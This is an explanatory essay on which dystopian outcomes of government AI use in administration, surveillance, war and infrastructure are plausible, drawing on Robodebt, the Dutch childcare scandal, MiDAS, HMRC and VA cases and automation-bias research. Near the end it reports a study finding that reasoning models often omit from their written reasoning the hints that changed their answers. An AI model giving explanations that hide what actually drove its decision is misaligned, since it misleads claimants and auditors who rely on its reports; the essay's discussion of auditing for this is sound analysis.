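# AI in surveillance, administration, war and infrastructure: which dystopian outcomes are plausible

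## What would count as a dystopian outcome, and how to judge one plausible

Governments and the companies that run public services use artificial intelligence (AI) in four areas where mistakes or abuse can affect people who never chose to deal with it. Police and border agencies use it to watch and identify people, welfare and tax offices to help decide what people receive or owe, armed forces to find targets, and power grid operators to help keep electricity flowing. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

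An AI system can do serious harm without the result being dystopian. Suppose a benefits office wrongly cuts off a thousand families. If a court can make the office explain itself, order repayment and have the software switched off, society still works more or less as it should. The outcome is much worse when that correction fails. It can fail because nobody can make the office answer for its decisions, which is a loss of accountability, or because people cannot get rid of the system even when everybody agrees it is bad, which is lock-in.

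### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of "good government" in which people often use the word, and an observer can check it against the facts.

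He breaks the relationship into seven elements, which an invented case illustrates. A welfare office stops a man's payments because software flagged him as a probable fraudster, and he appeals to a court. The case has an actor, the office, and a forum, the court (1). The office is obliged to appear (2). It must explain and justify, which takes more than a press release (3), and it must do so for its own conduct (4). The court can ask questions (5) and pass judgement (6), and the office may face consequences (7).

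Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates a real account from information that an office provides only when it suits it. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress, sometimes because a parliament acts on their findings.

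AI can damage this relationship at several points. Software cannot be the actor because it has no post to lose and no budget for a parliament to cut. The forum therefore needs a person or organisation behind the software, and there may be more than one candidate. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses whose developers agencies disclosed. The actor may also have no explanation to give. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that most electricity companies could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. That is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a regulator could summon those companies and learn very little.

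Consequences can fail even when a forum does its job. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, had violated in 74 cases. The courts had heard the cases and ruled, but the agency apparently did not fear the consequences of disobeying them. Accountability can break down in this way without AI, so it makes sense to ask how much of it existed before any AI system was deployed.

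### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change without unbearable sacrifice, even if most of them want to. A system is not locked in merely because replacing it would take two years and run well over budget.

News reports use "lock-in" more loosely. In March 2026 the US deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven, a Palantir platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets, become a "program of record", a status that brings stable, long-term funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the move as locking in the technology. It does not do so in the strict sense, because Congress can refuse the money and a later secretary can reverse the order. The government has also shown that it is willing to drop a supplier. Government Executive's *Agencies report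 over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using software from Anthropic, an AI developer, after the company refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Maven order is better described as entrenchment, meaning that it makes the system harder to abandon. Entrenchment may lead to lock-in, but any claim that it has done so needs its own evidence.

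Either outcome can occur without the other. Suppose a police chief runs a face-matching program that the city council has never heard of. He answers to nobody for it, but the contract is monthly, so his successor could let it lapse. Now suppose a pension agency makes every payment through one supplier's system. Officials are held accountable, since the minister reports to parliament each quarter, auditors publish each fault, and parliament has already forced out two ministers over the errors. But the system stays because replacing it would stop pensions for a year.

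Accountability, as Bovens stresses, mostly concerns what an actor has already done, while lock-in concerns what people can still do next. In practice, a lack of accountability and lock-in each make the other more likely. An official who does not have to explain a system has time to make other systems depend on it. If parliament's only remedy is then to stop pension payments, its threat to act is not very credible.

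Checks can prevent a deployment from leading to either outcome. A check is a court, election, audit, newspaper, strike or refusal that can stop or reverse a deployment. Some checks are also forums in Bovens's sense, but an ombudsman who can question an agency without power to stop anything is only a forum. Soldiers who refuse an order are a check but not a forum, because they stop the order without asking anyone to explain it.

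### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The label "AI" covers software that works in quite different ways, and a good deal of confusion about past disasters comes from ignoring this.

Rule-based automation applies if-then rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. The OECD notes that some specialists would not count it as AI. Several cases described as AI disasters are of this kind, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on a fixed formula for averaging income to demand money back from welfare recipients. Such cases are good evidence that a government can escape accountability with very simple technology, but poor evidence about how learning systems behave. When rule-based software goes wrong, an official with access to it can usually trace the fault to a particular rule.

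Statistical scoring uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to assign a number to a new one. ICE's "Hurricane Score", as Hendrix describes it, predicts whether a non-citizen whom the agency monitors outside detention will fail to comply with check-in requirements. Officers may weigh the score along with other factors. No one wrote a rule that explains why a particular person scored high, and if the program is a deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of adjustable weights, even its developers can find the score hard to explain.

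Governments use language models, which generate text, to summarise and translate documents and extract facts from them. ICE's ELITE, another Palantir product, uses generative AI to extract addresses from records and warrants, and a wrong address from such a system looks the same as a right one. According to a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained, ELITE places possible deportation targets on a map and gives each address a confidence score.

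An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database, without a person approving each step. A mistake may therefore take effect before anyone reads about it. Explaining the agent's conduct afterwards requires a record of every step, which the expert in Wilden's article believes most utilities lack.

Real products mix these. Maven automatically recognizes vehicles and buildings in sensor data, and it also used Anthropic's language model Claude, at least until the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

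### How far deployment has gone

In civil administration, the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", according to Government Executive. In surveillance, the inventory that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released in January 2026 has 238 entries, and Hendrix counts at least 23 that involve facial recognition or related biometric matching. In war, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official James Mazol put Maven's users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. It also reports that his colleague Cameron Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. The best figure for infrastructure comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which surveyed executives of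 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026 and found all 60 piloting or deploying traditional AI and 38% piloting or deploying agents, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. Most of the public numbers are American. In the OECD's 2023 index, which leaves out the United States and Germany, 70% of countries use AI to improve internal processes and 33% use it to improve the design and implementation of policy.

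These counts are less reliable than they look. Government Executive reports that federal uses more than doubled in a year, from 1,757, while Brookings reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Part of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting, not its strategy. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still in the pilot stage or earlier.

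The inventory is also too small for other reasons. It excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. A use is high-impact only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. DHS decided that ELITE, a tool ICE officers can use to choose which neighbourhoods to raid, does not meet this definition. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition extremely narrow.

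Even among deployed uses that agencies class as high-impact, Brookings found that over 85% lacked some of the required information on how the agency limits the risks. Bovens's distinction between transparency and accountability applies here. Citizens can learn from the inventory that a system exists, which is useful, but publication alone doesn't oblige any particular body to question the agency about it.

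### Four questions for a failure mode

A failure mode is a specific sequence of steps by which a deployment leads to a harm such as "AI tyranny". For example, the interior ministry links its cameras to the identity register, the police detain organisers before each protest, and the opposition can no longer assemble. Describing the steps lets people argue about each one.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that most writing on AI catastrophe is vague about the sequence of events that would lead to it, and proposes mapping each risk from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. Such a map shows where somebody could intervene. Chin also distinguishes harms that arise because a system fails at something people want from harms that arise because it succeeds at something they do not want. Government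 AI can cause both kinds. A face recognition error can lead to the wrong person's arrest, but a dictator may find an accurate system much more useful than an error-prone one.

Four questions then help to judge whether a failure mode is plausible:

1. Has it, or a close relative, already happened?
2. Does evidence support every step of the mechanism?
3. Do the people involved have reason to take those steps?
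4. What checks would stop or reverse it?

A precedent is the strongest evidence available, provided it closely resembles the forecast outcome. Robodebt is useful evidence about officials who trust a formula, but weak evidence about AI agents. Some forecasts have no full precedent. One is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their participation step by step. The case for such a forecast rests almost entirely on its proposed mechanism.

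The mundane steps in a proposed mechanism deserve the most suspicion, because writers tend to document the alarming technology at length but assume in passing that two agencies will share their data, or that nobody will switch the system off.

Motives matter because somebody has to buy the system, sign the order and obey it. Ordinary motives, such as saving money or fear of a rival, are enough. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". An official who thinks this way has reason to continue development even if he shares some of the worry behind those calls.

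Checks should be judged more by what they have done than by whether they exist on paper. In April 2026, US agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses of AI into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label. The deadline clearly had some force, but relabelling offered a way around it. New York's audit of its utilities' AI use cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. This is a different kind of check, an early warning whose value depends on who acts on it.

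### The arithmetic of long scenarios

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose it needs five steps, each with a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With a 90% chance per step, the total is about 59%, and with 50% it is about 3%.

People who encounter the five steps as a story seldom multiply the probabilities. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture, so it seems more likely, even though each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

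This calculation doesn't rule out every long scenario, because the steps are rarely independent. Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier ones have happened. For example, a government that has already paid for a national camera network is more likely than others to connect cameras to other systems. If the first step has a 70% chance and each of the other four has a 90% chance once the previous steps have happened, the total is 46%. Steps that have already happened drop out of the calculation. If three of the original five are done, the remaining two, at 70% each, give a total of 49%.

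The calculation also assumes a single chain. Three independent routes to the same outcome, at 17% each, give a 42% chance that at least one leads to it. Some accidents don't follow a chain at all. Chin, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", points out that in complex and tightly coupled systems, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. A low result from multiplying the steps is therefore less reassuring about a power grid than about a plot with five named conspirators.

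A forecaster also has to specify whether the claim concerns one particular country or any country. If ten governments each independently have a 17% chance of going through the five-step scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is about 84%.

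## Automated administration that no one answers for

Benefits and tax offices decide millions of small cases a year, mostly about people who have no lawyer. An office that automates these decisions carelessly can reach a point where nobody is able to explain a wrong one. This takes five steps:

1. Staff turn a policy into code.
2. The office sends out the result as an established fact.
3. The citizen has to disprove it.
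4. An appeal goes to staff who cannot say how the result came about.
5. When a court or parliament asks who is responsible, the ministry, the agency and the supplier each answer for only a part.

None of these steps requires clever software, and most of them don't require bad intentions either.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Turning policy into code is more than clerical work, because a program has to settle questions that the statute leaves open. For example, a law may tie a benefit to each fortnight's income without saying what happens when the office knows only the yearly total. A caseworker could ring the employer, but a programmer has to choose one answer in advance for everybody.

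Bovens and another Dutch scholar, Stavros Zouridis, described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. Officials there once judged each case themselves. Later they filled in screens that narrowed their choices, and eventually computers handled ordinary cases from start to finish. The officials' discretion, their freedom to choose between lawful answers, passed to the lawyers and programmers who designed the system. This has benefits, since a clerk without discretion can't play favourites. But Bovens and Zouridis worried that the designers were in effect making law with little scrutiny from parliaments or courts. If a designer misreads the law, the mistake harms everyone in the same position rather than just one clerk's clients.

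In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to holding anyone answerable for what software does. First, so many people contribute to a system that no single person's work seems to have caused the harm, a problem she called "many hands". Second, people treat bugs as inevitable and so blame no one in particular for them. Third, people blame the computer itself. When a clerk says that the computer shows a debt, for example, the discussion usually ends there. Fourth, software companies claim full ownership of their products but disclaim liability for the damage those products do. Nissenbaum was writing about ordinary programs, long before governments bought language models. One of her remedies was strict liability for some kinds of software, which would make producers pay for damage even if no one had been careless.

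### A debt made from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme went through all five steps, which the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) documents in unusual detail. The pilot began in April 2015. By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, but the government continued it until November 2019.

The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported for longer periods. According to the commission's account, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared those totals with the income that recipients had declared and told recipients to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. DHS then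 treated this average as the recipient's actual income and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period, so averaging puts her income at A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. In a simplified version of the rules, the first A$150 of fortnightly income doesn't count and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The sum is then:

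- excess benefit per fortnight: 0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175
- false debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × A$175 = A$2,275

A 10% penalty would bring the supposed debt to A$2,502.50, though she owes nothing. If she had earned A$500 every fortnight, the average would have been correct. The method therefore worked for people with steady wages but gave wrong results for people who moved in and out of work, who are the most likely to need the benefit.

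Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find evidence up to five years old or accept the debt. For certain periods the letters had no contact numbers and didn't explain why or how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department also hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to deal with the inquiries. A whistle-blower at Centrelink, the welfare payments office, said that officers weren't allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

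Responsibility was split among three agencies. DHS ran the scheme, the Department of Social Services handled the policy, and the tax office supplied the data. A tax official told the commission that his office had taken no specific steps to make sure that every use of the data was lawful under social security law. The proposal to a cabinet committee didn't mention averaging, and it assured ministers that DHS would not change how it assessed income. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials in both departments withheld information, and the commission concluded that they had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office.

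The extracts from Self Employed Australia also show that the government had good reason to expect errors. The commission read the pilot as indicating that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

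### A watch list in the Netherlands, a questionnaire in Michigan

For years, the Dutch tax administration demanded that parents repay a full year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. It also labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters without good evidence. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the benefits office had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in a system that scored applications for risk. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and Law* (2024), again found failures in all three branches of the state.

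*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) helps explain how ordinary caseworkers could take part in this for so long. It applies a method from safety engineering that looks for missing controls between the parts of an organisation. Drawing largely on an investigation that the accountancy firm PwC had carried out for the government, it identifies three missing controls.

Several divisions of the tax administration could enter and update warnings in a central database, each under its own standards. A caseworker who opened a file therefore couldn't tell who had registered a warning, changed it or acted on it, which is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

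The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any signal about them and forwarded it to caseworkers. This extra scrutiny gave caseworkers more chances to find fault, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test the risk models, so old suspicions influenced new ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

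The third failure was a misunderstanding about a tick box labelled "1x1". Some staff used it to mark a person whose case needed further assessment, but caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been wrongly told that it meant verified fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan. Parents who were refused more time to pay had no way of knowing why.

Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that private contractors had helped build. When records didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the agency could seize wages and tax refunds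 to collect it.

Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is not evidence of intent. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. In 2022, nine years after the system's launch, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

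### The pattern since 2020

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, repeated several of these mistakes in 2025, after Robodebt and the Dutch affair had become standard warnings. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, explains how. HMRC obtained flight data from the Home Office to find parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming child benefit. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the full rollout and thought the payroll check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases.

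The flight data included people who had booked a flight but never taken it. One family whose benefit was suspended had not flown because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic also appeared to have emigrated. To get their money back, parents had to supply documents such as return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

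By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the suspended claimants (about 14,000) were eligible and 38% were ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000", which probably leaves out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored automatically when it later checked payroll records. The 59% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

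No senior official was in charge of the project. Staff had dropped the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, believing they had the authority to do so. A cross-government board had approved sharing the data, but its remit didn't cover how HMRC then used them. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. If so, an office can reverse the burden of proof and lose track of who is responsible even when people make every decision.

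In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated some payments to the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. The software reads the documents, applies fixed rules, and can approve a claim without human involvement. It can't refuse a claim, and any it doesn't approve go to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 approvals from the year to August 2024. It estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 approvals had a legal or procedural deficiency.

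The evidence supported most of the approvals, so the headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) is wrong. The inspectors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million in underpayments and overpayments. In one case the software apparently confused pulmonary hypertension with the ordinary high blood pressure that the veteran had developed through his service.

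Nearly all the decisions lacked a proper account of the reasons. Most listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 letters left out "favorable findings", which are facts the VA has accepted and is bound by in later reviews. A widow would want a record of these if her payments were later questioned. An analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions weren't listing all the evidence, and the office closed the report the same month without fixing the problem. Its checklist for reviewing automated decisions didn't cover the missing items, though its checklist for human decisions did.

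Congress said in a 2022 law that automation of claims "should not be end-to-end". According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the modernisation plan the VA then sent to Congress didn't disclose that some approvals were fully automated. The VA maintains that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, but it has promised better letters by the end of October 2026.

In June 2025, the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, announced the WISeR model, to start in six states in January 2026. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and receive a share of the spending that their reviews avert. This gives the companies a financial interest in refusals, although a licensed clinician must make any refusal and the agency adjusts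 the companies' pay for quality. The design also divides responsibility between the agency, the contractor and the clinician. It is evidence about motives, but it would be a precedent like MiDAS only if there were a record of wrongful refusals.

### Harsh policy or bad technology

AI arguably had little to do with these scandals. Robodebt's formula would fit in one spreadsheet cell, and officials had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The commission describes a "powerful drive for savings" and public servants who were prepared to oblige their ministers. HMRC's mistake was a staffing decision. In the Netherlands, the practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit came from a strict reading of the law rather than an algorithm, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading for years.

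I would not go so far as to call the technology innocent.

Automation removed the cost of manual review, which had limited how much harm a bad policy could do. DHS had been reviewing about 20,000 discrepancies for each year by hand. Robodebt's 866,857 possible overpayments over three years average about 289,000 a year, or 14 times as many. No department could have afforded to have officers examine that many files, and the officers would have seen the errors.

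The Dutch case involved both fixed rules and risk models that learned from data. Enbergs and colleagues trace part of the harm to the way the monitoring list fed back into those models. The case is the best precedent here for a learning system making an administrative injustice worse, though it covers only scoring.

Automation can also make an office fairer and faster. VA officials credit automated tools with helping them process a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Who bears the cost of an error depends largely on which decisions an office automates. The government usually pays at first when the VA's software wrongly approves a survivor's claim, whereas MiDAS's false fraud findings cost people who had just lost their jobs. Even approval-only systems can underpay people.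 In a separate review of automated burial claims, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that 83% contained an error and that 2,000 led to underpayments, worth about $1.9 million in total.

### How long correction took

Courts, inquiries and journalists uncovered all the scandals above, and none of these systems became locked in, which counts against the bleakest predictions. But the delays allowed a great deal of harm.

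| Case | Start | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 | Government drops averaging, November 2019 | 4 years 7 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, when the office stopped payments to a group of families whom the ombudsman later defended | Highest administrative court abandons its strict reading, October 2019 | About 5 years |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Agency ends fully automated fraud findings, 2015 | About 2 years |
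| VA survivor claims | May 2020 | Similar errors still present in November 2025 | Over 5 years |
| HMRC child benefit | August 2025 | HMRC stops opening cases, end of October 2025 | About 3 months |

HMRC changed its procedures within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. Parents noticed at once that their money had stopped, and HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from them in about six months. Members of Parliament passed on complaints, and The Detail and the Guardian broke the story, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. In the VA's case, survivors were mostly receiving the right money, so few had reason to complain about a missing list of evidence. Agencies seem to correct errors fastest when the harm is obvious and the victims can make themselves heard. Harm to people with old debts, poor English or a reputation as fraudsters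 is less obvious, and they are less able to make themselves heard.

Official checks often failed even when people used them. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual Robodebt cases, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing such first-instance rulings when they involve significant points of law, and alerting senior officials to them. It also proposed a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. These reforms are sensible, and the need for them shows how easily a department could lose cases repeatedly without anyone outside noticing a pattern.

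Early official figures can mislead a forum as well. HMRC's chief executive told the Treasury Committee in November 2025 that more than 3,600 of the suspended claimants still qualified, as the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports. That figure counted only the cases HMRC had confirmed by the end of October. By January the number of restored claims had risen to about 17,000, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

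The governments faced uneven consequences. The Dutch cabinet fell, but the same prime minister led the next one. HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by April 2026, against estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout. An agency comparing such amounts has little financial reason to be more careful next time. After the Robodebt report, the Australian government said it would consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

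### Whether newer models can give reasons

The Robodebt commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would help a great deal with rule-based software. An expert who saw the instruction "divide by 26" would have found Robodebt's flaw quickly. But if an agency used a language model and published its billions of numerical weights, the same expert could learn almost nothing from them about why the model refused a particular claim.

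Language models could nevertheless improve the letters people receive. The VA's software couldn't detect when a decision needed a fuller explanation. A language model could read the whole file, list each document with its date and explain the decision clearly to the claimant. It could also help an overworked appeals officer find evidence that the first reviewer missed, such as a payslip.

A clear explanation may not be the true one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a benefits office that relied on this kind of explanation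 could send out a lawful-sounding letter about income when the applicant's surname had changed the decision. That fault would be harder to notice than the one in the VA's bare letters, which looked deficient to anyone who knew the law.

An auditor can check a model without relying on its explanations by running the same application again with a different surname or nationality and seeing whether the result changes. This wouldn't work with a caseworker who remembers the first version. The test requires the agency to keep the exact model, instructions and documents it used, but suppliers regularly retire old models, and an appeal may arrive years after the decision. Robodebt's recipients had to produce records from up to five years back, and an agency that decides claims with a language model would need to keep its own records for at least as long.

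## Human review that approves whatever the machine proposes

HMRC staff made every child benefit suspension by hand, yet most of the people they cut off were entitled to the money. Human review of a machine's output before it takes effect is still the standard safeguard in welfare, policing and war. It appeals because software can handle the volume while an official is supposed to catch the mistakes and answer for the result.

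This failure begins when an agency adopts a system on the understanding that people will check its proposals. The number of cases grows faster than the number of reviewers. Reviewers learn that they can approve a proposal with one click but must explain a rejection in writing, and that nobody asks about the cases they approved. After a while they approve nearly everything. The agency still tells courts and parliament that a human makes each decision, which is literally true, and when a serious error comes to light it blames the reviewer who approved it.

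### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer has a realistic chance of stopping a wrong decision. The reviewer needs time to read the case, information that doesn't come from the system, and authority to reject the system's proposal without being penalized. An official who sees only a risk score has nothing to check it against, and one who has the whole file but must decide 100 cases a day can't use it without missing that target.

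Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so even a nominal human role can exempt a decision. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. Only seven call for "meaningful" oversight, and none defines it precisely. These seven do suggest that overseers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

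A high approval rate does not prove that review has failed. If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves those 99 and rejects the other. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even where one's own judgement or other evidence would contradict it. A reviewer with this bias might also approve 99 cases, including the bad one, and reject a good one. To tell the two reviewers apart, an agency has to check their decisions in cases where the system was wrong, for example by slipping files with known errors into the queue.

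Selective adherence is a different fault, in which a reviewer follows the machine's advice when it fits her prejudices and overrides it when it doesn't. Her frequent overrides may make her look independent.

### Minutes per case

If a system produces 1,000 cases a day, ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on files have 4.2 minutes per case. That falls to 25 seconds if the volume grows tenfold and the team stays the same size. Early reports described Israeli officers approving targets in Gaza within seconds, though *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers those reports probably wrong.

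Suppose reading a file properly takes 20 minutes. The team can then read 210 files a day, which is 21% of the original volume but only 2.1% of the new one. Suppose also that the system gets 5% of cases wrong, and that the reviewers pick files at random and catch every error in the files they read. They catch about 10 errors a day at either volume, but the errors they miss rise from about 40 a day to about 490, even though the reviewers are just as diligent and have the same powers.

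The agency could hire 90 more reviewers, but this would use up much of the saving that made the system attractive. It could instead send reviewers only the cases that the system marks as low-confidence. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but high-confidence errors would then go through unread.

A system's accuracy also makes its errors harder to catch. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day from a system that errs once in 200 will see an error about every other day, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

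Complacent review doesn't necessarily make the final decisions worse. If a system errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 4% of decisions end up wrong. If a better system errs in 1% of cases and its reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 0.9% end up wrong. Citizens are better off with the second system, even though its reviewers do little. The trouble comes later, when the system's accuracy drops and nobody notices, or when the agency cites the same review process as a reason to trust a worse system.

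### What experiments have found

People can trust a machine too much, or too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In two accidents in 2003, Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, and three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

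Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects.

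In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9%. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

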